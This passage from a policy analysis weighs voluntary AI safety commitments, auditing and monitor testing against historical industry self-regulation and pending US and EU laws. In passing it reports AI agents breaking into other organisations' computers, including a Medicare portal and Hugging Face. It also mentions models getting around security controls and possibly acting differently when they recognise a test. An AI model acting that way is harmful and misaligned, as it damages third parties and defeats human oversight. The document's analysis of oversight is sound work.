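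Deadlines make the Accord easier to check, as they did for the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the company meets the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything. It can also hire the auditor a month before it has to set minimum standards for its controls. Hiring the auditor first could be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards early. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes.

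The French-led declaration on warnings of serious incidents, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", also includes a promise to allow some independent testing. Ten AI companies have signed it, including Mistral and Cohere, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not. Together, the two agreements cover more companies than either does alone, but neither sets a test that all of them must pass.

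### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

A company that breaks a voluntary promise might still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Accord's public promises could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. Around the time of the Accord, the FTC was reportedly already investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the scope of the inquiry was unclear.

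The FTC has used this power against broken privacy promises. In 2011, it accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that bound its future conduct. Facebook faced no large penalty until 2019, when it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

This threat works best for specific promises. If a company said it had hired an independent auditor when it hadn't, the FTC could point to a clear false statement. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". A company could also avoid an accusation of deception by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it, much as AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks. The FTC can therefore discourage companies from lying about their safety measures, but that doesn't oblige them to keep those measures.

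### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The most common objection is that a company can choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate and each of five auditors would independently notice this 80% of the time. An auditor chosen at random would miss the problem 20% of the time. But if the company could find out beforehand what each auditor would conclude, it could get a favourable report whenever at least one of them missed the problem, which would happen 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

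Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the leaders of the company they audit. Sacks replies that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect problems. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

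The Cato Institute sees the freedom to choose as an advantage, because companies don't have to wait for the government to license auditors. It also argues that an audit would help courts tell recklessness from an accident. If a company ignores an auditor's warning about a weak safeguard and criminals later exploit the weakness, the audit report could be valuable evidence for the victims. This gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to prefer auditors who put fewer warnings in writing.

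The best reply is METR's record, which is good evidence that an invited reviewer can publish bad news and still get invited back. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk, because of problems such as its sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

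METR is an unusually prominent non-profit, though, and people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it after a bad review. A small commercial auditor that depends on one large client would have more to lose, and fewer people would ask why it had lost the contract. Desai suggests that auditors disclose their business relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. These measures wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, but they would help readers judge how serious it is.

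Some of the pressure on evaluators comes from the government. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted many safety reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often want slower AI development. An evaluator can be independent of a company and still have strong views about AI. Publishing the evidence is the best way to address doubts about an evaluator's independence or views, because readers can then judge the findings without trusting the evaluator.

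### Can six people check a frontier company?

The security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thought the six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He expected them to find real problems in the areas they reached and to miss others elsewhere. John Strand, who owns a security company, called the scheme the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely allow this kind of oversight voluntarily.

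Even a small outside team can find flaws quickly. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks, and in those six person-weeks the two found several new flaws. Apollo's team will have roughly 100 person-weeks. But the researchers' quick results don't show that they found most of the flaws, and may mean that there were many to find.

Outsiders can also test a company's monitors instead of reading records at random, because random reading would probably miss failures as rare as Anthropic's break-ins. They could give a monitor 100 examples of known misbehaviour and count how many it flagged. If it caught 95, that would be evidence that it catches most misbehaviour in the thousands of runs they never read, provided that the examples resembled real misbehaviour. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitors could therefore be a good use of a small team.

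### Access that a company can withdraw

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, as Facebook and Twitter did when they cut off researchers' access to data. OpenAI may not need to withdraw Apollo's access, because the pilot lasts only four months and OpenAI can choose not to renew it. An evaluator that hopes to have its access renewed has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if nobody threatens the evaluator.

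Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators see. CNA reports that they fear an evaluator's staff could take valuable secrets to a competitor, and METR will be working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and supplied devices that never left the building. These precautions protect trade secrets without giving the company control over the conclusions.

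The main protection against a company withdrawing evaluators' access is publicity. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, journalists, customers and Anthropic's own employees would want to know why. That prospect would probably be a strong deterrent soon after a major incident, but a weaker one when there hasn't been one recently. It would be weaker still if the company reduced access gradually instead of ending it.

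None of these arrangements gives outsiders the power to delay a model. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, warned in 2024 in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without "hard constraints", companies can easily persuade themselves to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors. The Accord's board committees are supposed to ensure that companies fix problems, but the signatories did not agree on what a committee must do when an auditor finds a serious one. An embedded evaluator could have urged OpenAI's staff to stop the hacking test in June, but the staff could still have let it continue.

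## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Biologists, nuclear operators, chemical companies and aircraft makers all policed themselves to some extent long before AI companies did, and outsiders have had decades to study the results. In each case, the experts' behavior mattered, but so did the outside bodies with power over them, such as a funding body or a regulator that could close a plant.

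### Recombinant DNA

In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, thought this was dangerous. Berg put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues. A year later, Herbert Boyer described methods that made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms, so many other laboratories could soon do similar work.

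In July 1974, a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to stop some of these experiments voluntarily. A conference at Asilomar, California, ended the moratorium in February 1975. It recommended stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments and advised against doing a few of them at all. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made them a condition of its grants.

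The best evidence for voluntary restraint comes from the months before the guidelines existed. Scientists everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit. Some of them disagreed with it, and nobody could punish them for ignoring it.

But the danger turned out to be close to non-existent. Kurzweil credited the Asilomar guidelines with keeping genetic engineering safe, though the field would probably have been safe without them. The case therefore can't show whether the precautions would have worked against a real threat. The scientists may have been right to be careful, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. Researchers still disagree about whether the scientists should have known in 1975 that the danger was so small.

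Grace thinks the safety procedures would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* that scientists developed for safety were hardier than they had believed. In her hypothetical example, organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of escape. This would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.

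Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field if the evidence of danger had been stronger but still uncertain. They wanted to continue their experiments and tended to think other people's were riskier. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

After the moratorium ended, academic biologists followed the guidelines in large part because of funding rules, since few could afford to lose their NIH money. Companies are a more interesting test because the guidelines never bound them. They apparently always complied, and Grace reports that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations. She attributes this to social pressure and strong incentives, and points out that companies had more money to spend on safety.

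The threat of law also encouraged scientists to restrain themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions might face if their research hurt someone. His talk frightened the audience, and they agreed on recommendations the next day. Many also hoped that writing their own rules would keep Congress from imposing others.

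This would be harder to repeat today. The field was small in 1975, and the moratorium came before there was much money to be made from the research. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that scientists would now find it harder to reach a voluntary consensus, partly because competition and commercial pressure have grown.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led American power companies to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other power companies, who know from experience how a control room should work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the companies' chief executives see one another's ratings at a private annual meeting.

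In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, Joseph Rees describes the institute's success as surprising. The title refers to the companies' shared fate. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong reason to care how the others ran their plants.

Reactor owners also have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Federal law makes every owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting their premiums. As Trout explains, insurers can act as private regulators because they can monitor their customers and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them.

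INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could order a plant to close. Joseph Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The business researchers King and Lenox wrote in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO, the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant for years, but the company that ran it did too little. In March 1987, the NRC, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company, whose leaders left the following year. Pressure from peers seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

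Nuclear plants improved greatly over this period. According to INPO, the typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none in a typical year by the late 2000s. The average plant produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Output is an indirect measure of safety, because a plant that keeps breaking down can't produce much electricity.

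It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. But INPO probably deserves some credit for improvements in management. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) quotes a history of the NRC, according to which the regulator deferred to INPO's initiatives in the mid-1980s, when the industry was resisting "intrusive" government inspections of how companies managed their plants.

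The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1985, an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%, according to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* by POGO, a group that investigates government failures. Even if nothing had improved, the chance of avoiding such an accident for the 41 years since would have been 24% (0.5 raised to the power of 41/20). The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, because shutdowns used to be common enough for a decline to be measurable.

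There was also at least one serious near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the top of the reactor vessel down to a thin steel lining. David Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that a break in the lining could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years, but both it and the NRC failed to catch the problem.

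INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents the public from judging a plant or INPO. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Such secrecy is easier to accept when the regulator can read the reports and act on them.

Some critics think INPO is too strict. The blogger Devanney complains that it has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and that it focuses on safety without weighing the cost. He may be right about the paperwork, but that would also show that an industry body can push its members to do more than they would choose to. Most critics of self-regulation in AI worry that it would be too lax.

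### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes mainly in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

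The Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, including how to prevent pollution and prepare for emergencies. But the codes did not require companies to cut pollution by a specific amount. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

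A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied it, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

Chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions to the US government, so King and Lenox could check whether the programme worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of each size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

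Companies in the programme polluted more than similar companies from the start, and they improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

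The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but that total doesn't show whether Responsible Care helped. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox's main explanation is that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. A widely distrusted company has the most to gain from joining, and if outsiders can't tell members apart, membership hides the worst of them. The programme also aimed to protect the industry's reputation, which a company can do by changing what people believe about pollution instead of reducing it. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

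Their study also had trouble separating the effect of joining from the effect of which companies join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, members would improve slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with that plant. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana is then more likely to be due to the programme.

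They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier working paper with somewhat fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mostly found no significant effect on pollution per employee, with a likely range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. But in both versions, they found no meaningful reduction in pollution from the programme. They suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

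The same two researchers found a quite different effect on accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%, or by about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

This result depends heavily on the method. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, so the benefit appears only after the researchers adjust for the kinds of company that joined. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29% of the 2.25 that members would otherwise have had by that estimate. The researchers estimate that this reduction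 saved $180 million a year, but they found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

In the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why the same programme might have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying more attention to safety. Pollution mostly harms other people, some of it was legal, and reducing it may require expensive new equipment. The programme therefore seems to have worked best where companies already had good reasons to act, as we would expect from the economic argument about AI companies.

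The trade association eventually changed the programme and required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Self-regulation can therefore correct itself, but in this case outsiders helped to expose the problem, using data that the law required companies to publish.

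### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners, but manufacturers do much of the checking. The FAA can't employ enough specialists to examine every part of a plane, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. In 2009, it gave Boeing more control by letting the company choose and manage the employees who represented the FAA.

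Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

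Investigators found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA staff knowing, and had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

Commercial pressure made this worse. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the training proved necessary. A prominent description of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. The US House transport committee, which investigated the crashes, published results from a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who did certification work, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

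After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

Customers and liability gave Boeing strong reasons to prevent the 737 MAX crashes, but they were not enough. The danger was in its main product, the victims were its customers' passengers, and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion. Its managers probably didn't choose to accept that loss. They were under pressure to meet a schedule, and the people who could have shown them the danger didn't have enough independence or information.

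When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do the work. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Flying had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated checks, so the lesson is only that a regulator relying on company experts needs enough knowledge of its own to notice when they are wrong.

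### What separated the successes from the failures

The four cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared damage from one failure | High: one accident could have brought strict laws for everyone | Very high: public opposition and shared accident costs | High for reputation, low for the cost of pollution | Fairly low: most of the commercial damage fell on Boeing |
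| Inspection | Safety committees under NIH rules | Teams from INPO and other companies | Companies assessed themselves until the later reforms | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
| Sanctions | Loss of NIH funding | Higher premiums, embarrassment before peers, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | The FAA could refuse approval or ground the plane |
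| Regulator in reserve | Congress could have passed a law | The NRC could close a plant | Pollution law existed, but no regulator enforced the programme's codes | The FAA, which knew too little about MCAS |
| Timing | Before any known harm | After Three Mile Island | After Bhopal | The main corrections came after two crashes |

Nuclear power has the best record of self-regulation against a danger that was certainly real. One company's failure could damage the others, experts inspected the plants, and companies faced penalties for falling short. Chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation, but nobody checked their claims or punished them for falling short. In the Tuck article, King similarly says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that more successful ones often have third parties check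 compliance.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that having a regulator who can step in is not enough if the regulator doesn't know what is happening. King and Lenox likewise conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders need information to know whom to punish, and they may be unwilling to punish an industry they depend on.

Four cases can't prove which features matter most, especially because researchers tend to study famous successes and disasters. Self-regulation of dangerous technology may also be unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Private groups were more likely to act when the risk was prominent, the field was small, respected scientists supported them and the government seemed ready to step in.

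AI companies have some of these advantages. Only a few companies build the most capable models, respected scientists have warned about the danger, and the attack on Hugging Face drew much more attention to it. The companies also acted before AI had caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, although their biggest changes in 2026 came after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

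AI companies share less of the damage from one another's failures than nuclear companies do. An AI disaster could bring strict laws for the whole industry, but no system makes Google or Meta help pay for an accident at OpenAI, and customers who leave OpenAI after a security failure may switch to one of them. Trout would like the leading AI companies to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's, but he doesn't expect them to unless a law requires insurance.

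AI companies have begun to accept inspection by embedded evaluators, which puts them ahead of the early Responsible Care programme. These evaluators are also more independent than the Boeing staff who worked on the FAA's behalf. But they have no equivalent of the NRC to report to, and the White House Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. The European and Californian laws don't fill this gap, because they rely mainly on self-assessment.

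AI also has no equivalent of the NIH. Frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who have no common safety rules. AI companies might follow a good standard voluntarily, as biotechnology companies did with the NIH guidelines. But the government had already imposed those guidelines on most scientists in the biotechnology field.

### Where the comparison breaks down

American power companies mostly served their own regions when they founded INPO, so they could help one another without losing customers. King and Lenox mention this weak competition as one reason INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers.

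Nuclear inspectors also work with machines that change slowly. What they learn at one reactor can stay useful for decades at others of the same design. AI models change much faster, so by the time six evaluators understand one well, the company may be training its successor.

Safety is also harder to measure in AI. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdowns are easy to count, and chemical companies have to report their emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The public record of AI incidents is much patchier, so a company that searches hard for failures can appear less safe than one that doesn't search at all. Tests could fill part of the gap, but AI models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

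AI models are also much easier to copy than reactors. The NRC can close a plant, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In this respect, AI is closer to the organisms that worried Berg, which could have multiplied outside the laboratory. But the scientists of 1974 could pause the work by persuading a small field, mostly funded by the same source.

A known problem is much easier to fix in an AI model than in an aircraft, provided that the company is willing to act and the model hasn't already spread beyond its control. The 737 MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA corrected it. An AI company can update a model that runs on its own computers for every user at once, or switch it off within minutes.

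## Would binding rules protect better?

The companies' own measures leave serious gaps, but they would be adequate in the looser sense if every law that could realistically replace them left larger gaps. Law therefore has to meet the same five conditions. It can add most to adoption, coverage and detection, where voluntary measures have done worst. It adds less to foresight and remedy, because legislators and companies depend on much the same experts to tell them what is dangerous and what works.

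### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that EU law covers more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law. But the AI Act's text doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators.

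In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws leave outside evaluation optional and require companies only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require an independent audit every year from 2028. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

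California's legislators have also considered bills on organisations that verify AI companies' safety work (SB 813) and on standards for AI auditors (AB 1405). OpenAI backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, auditor standards, biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four on 8 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

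At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. Yet ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that Anthropic got no due process. Without a law, companies may therefore face less predictable government intervention.

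### Federal bills after the November elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This makes a federal AI law more likely, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In March, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still had no consensus on the core ideas, or on whether a federal law should override state laws. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

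Three proposals illustrate the main options:

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the elections | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it | Referred to two House committees | A private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |
| Who checks | Auditors every year, plus licensed private verifiers for the largest companies | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
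| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | The NSA, in effect, because release generally depends on carrying out its recommendations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements increase with a company's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A company that also has revenues above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. If its revenues exceed $5 billion and this spending exceeds $10 billion, it must also hire a licensed verifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend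 a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could fine companies that disobey up to $10 million a day.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The version Obernolte introduced would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

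A federal law could leave people less protected than they are now if it overrode the Illinois law and placed fewer checks on companies. In June, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the override from an earlier draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the NSA 30 days, and sometimes another 30, to test whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk notes that the company can release the model if the government doesn't finish in time. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through.

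Anthropic's draft gives the government the narrowest power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers. No AI company has disclosed an incident that caused that much harm. Under either bill, the government probably couldn't have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026 unless somebody had already expected a far worse attack than the one on Hugging Face.

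### What law can add

A law applies even to companies that refuse to make voluntary commitments. In 2025, for example, Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but the AI Act's duties still apply to the models it offers in Europe.

A binding rule can also remove the penalty for being careful. In the earlier example, a month's delay left the company $4 billion worse off because customers went to its rivals. If a law made every rival take the same precaution, the company would gain $500 million instead. Companies that obey the same rule also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because they aren't making an agreement with one another.

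Binding rules would help detection mainly by making companies report incidents. OpenAI told the government about its agents' access to a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. The 15 days would start when the company discovered the incident, so the deadline would not help with break-ins that nobody has noticed. A duty to monitor would help more with those.

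The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. Anthropic would count a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, although its definition separately covers stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk and some kinds of deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and may not have fitted the other categories, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under Anthropic's definition. In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for a stricter rule, which would require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

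Law can also protect employees who report dangers. Bullock criticises the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act for protecting only people who reported violations of federal law. An employee might know of a serious danger that breaks no law, especially while there are few AI laws. Given OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed, protecting such employees could considerably affect what outsiders learn.

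### How law could fail

A regulator may not understand what it regulates. Bullock thinks the Illinois audit law is well designed but doubts that the state can run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies based elsewhere. The federal government has far more expertise, though he notes that the Secretary of Commerce, who would play an important role, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. He recommends starting early, because an agency can't build the necessary skills in a few months once there is an emergency. Government staff can acquire those skills, as CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent showed.

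Rules can also go out of date. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years but would only allow them to raise the thresholds. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and the law would no longer cover a company that trained only models of that size. Anthropic's framework sets its threshold ten times lower and suggests eventually using a model's capabilities instead.

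Some also fear that strict rules would drive AI development abroad, particularly to China. But a company that moved would escape the FRONTIER Act only if it gave up American business, because the bill covers developers that operate in American commerce wherever they train their models. The concern is stronger for open-weight models, because Americans can download one from a foreign developer that has no American staff or assets, and a fine would have little effect on such a developer.

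Delay could also help foreign competitors. Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by six weeks, which is longer than a 30-day review, so one review would probably not decide a race with China. Repeated reviews could be a bigger burden, because a company that substantially changed its model every six weeks would spend most of its time waiting for the government.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

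Sacks and the Washington Examiner accuse large AI companies of wanting rules their smaller competitors can't afford, and Vance hinted at the same thing with his "Trojan horse" remark. Stanciuc writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenues of $20 billion spends 0.1% of them on it, while one with revenues of $50 million spends 40%.

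The companies answer that the rules should exempt small developers. Anthropic praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies when it endorsed the bill. Its June framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only from companies that spend at least $1 billion over three years. For a company at that threshold, $20 million a year would be 6% of its spending, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep it out of the market. This is a good answer for start-ups, as long as Congress keeps the thresholds.

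There is better evidence for a different criticism, that the largest companies get rules that are too weak. CSIS found that modest state bills that matched existing industry practice became law, while the strictest bills failed. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

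A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could suit large companies very well. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade associations supported the June draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, quickly raised concerns about its override of state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set the standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

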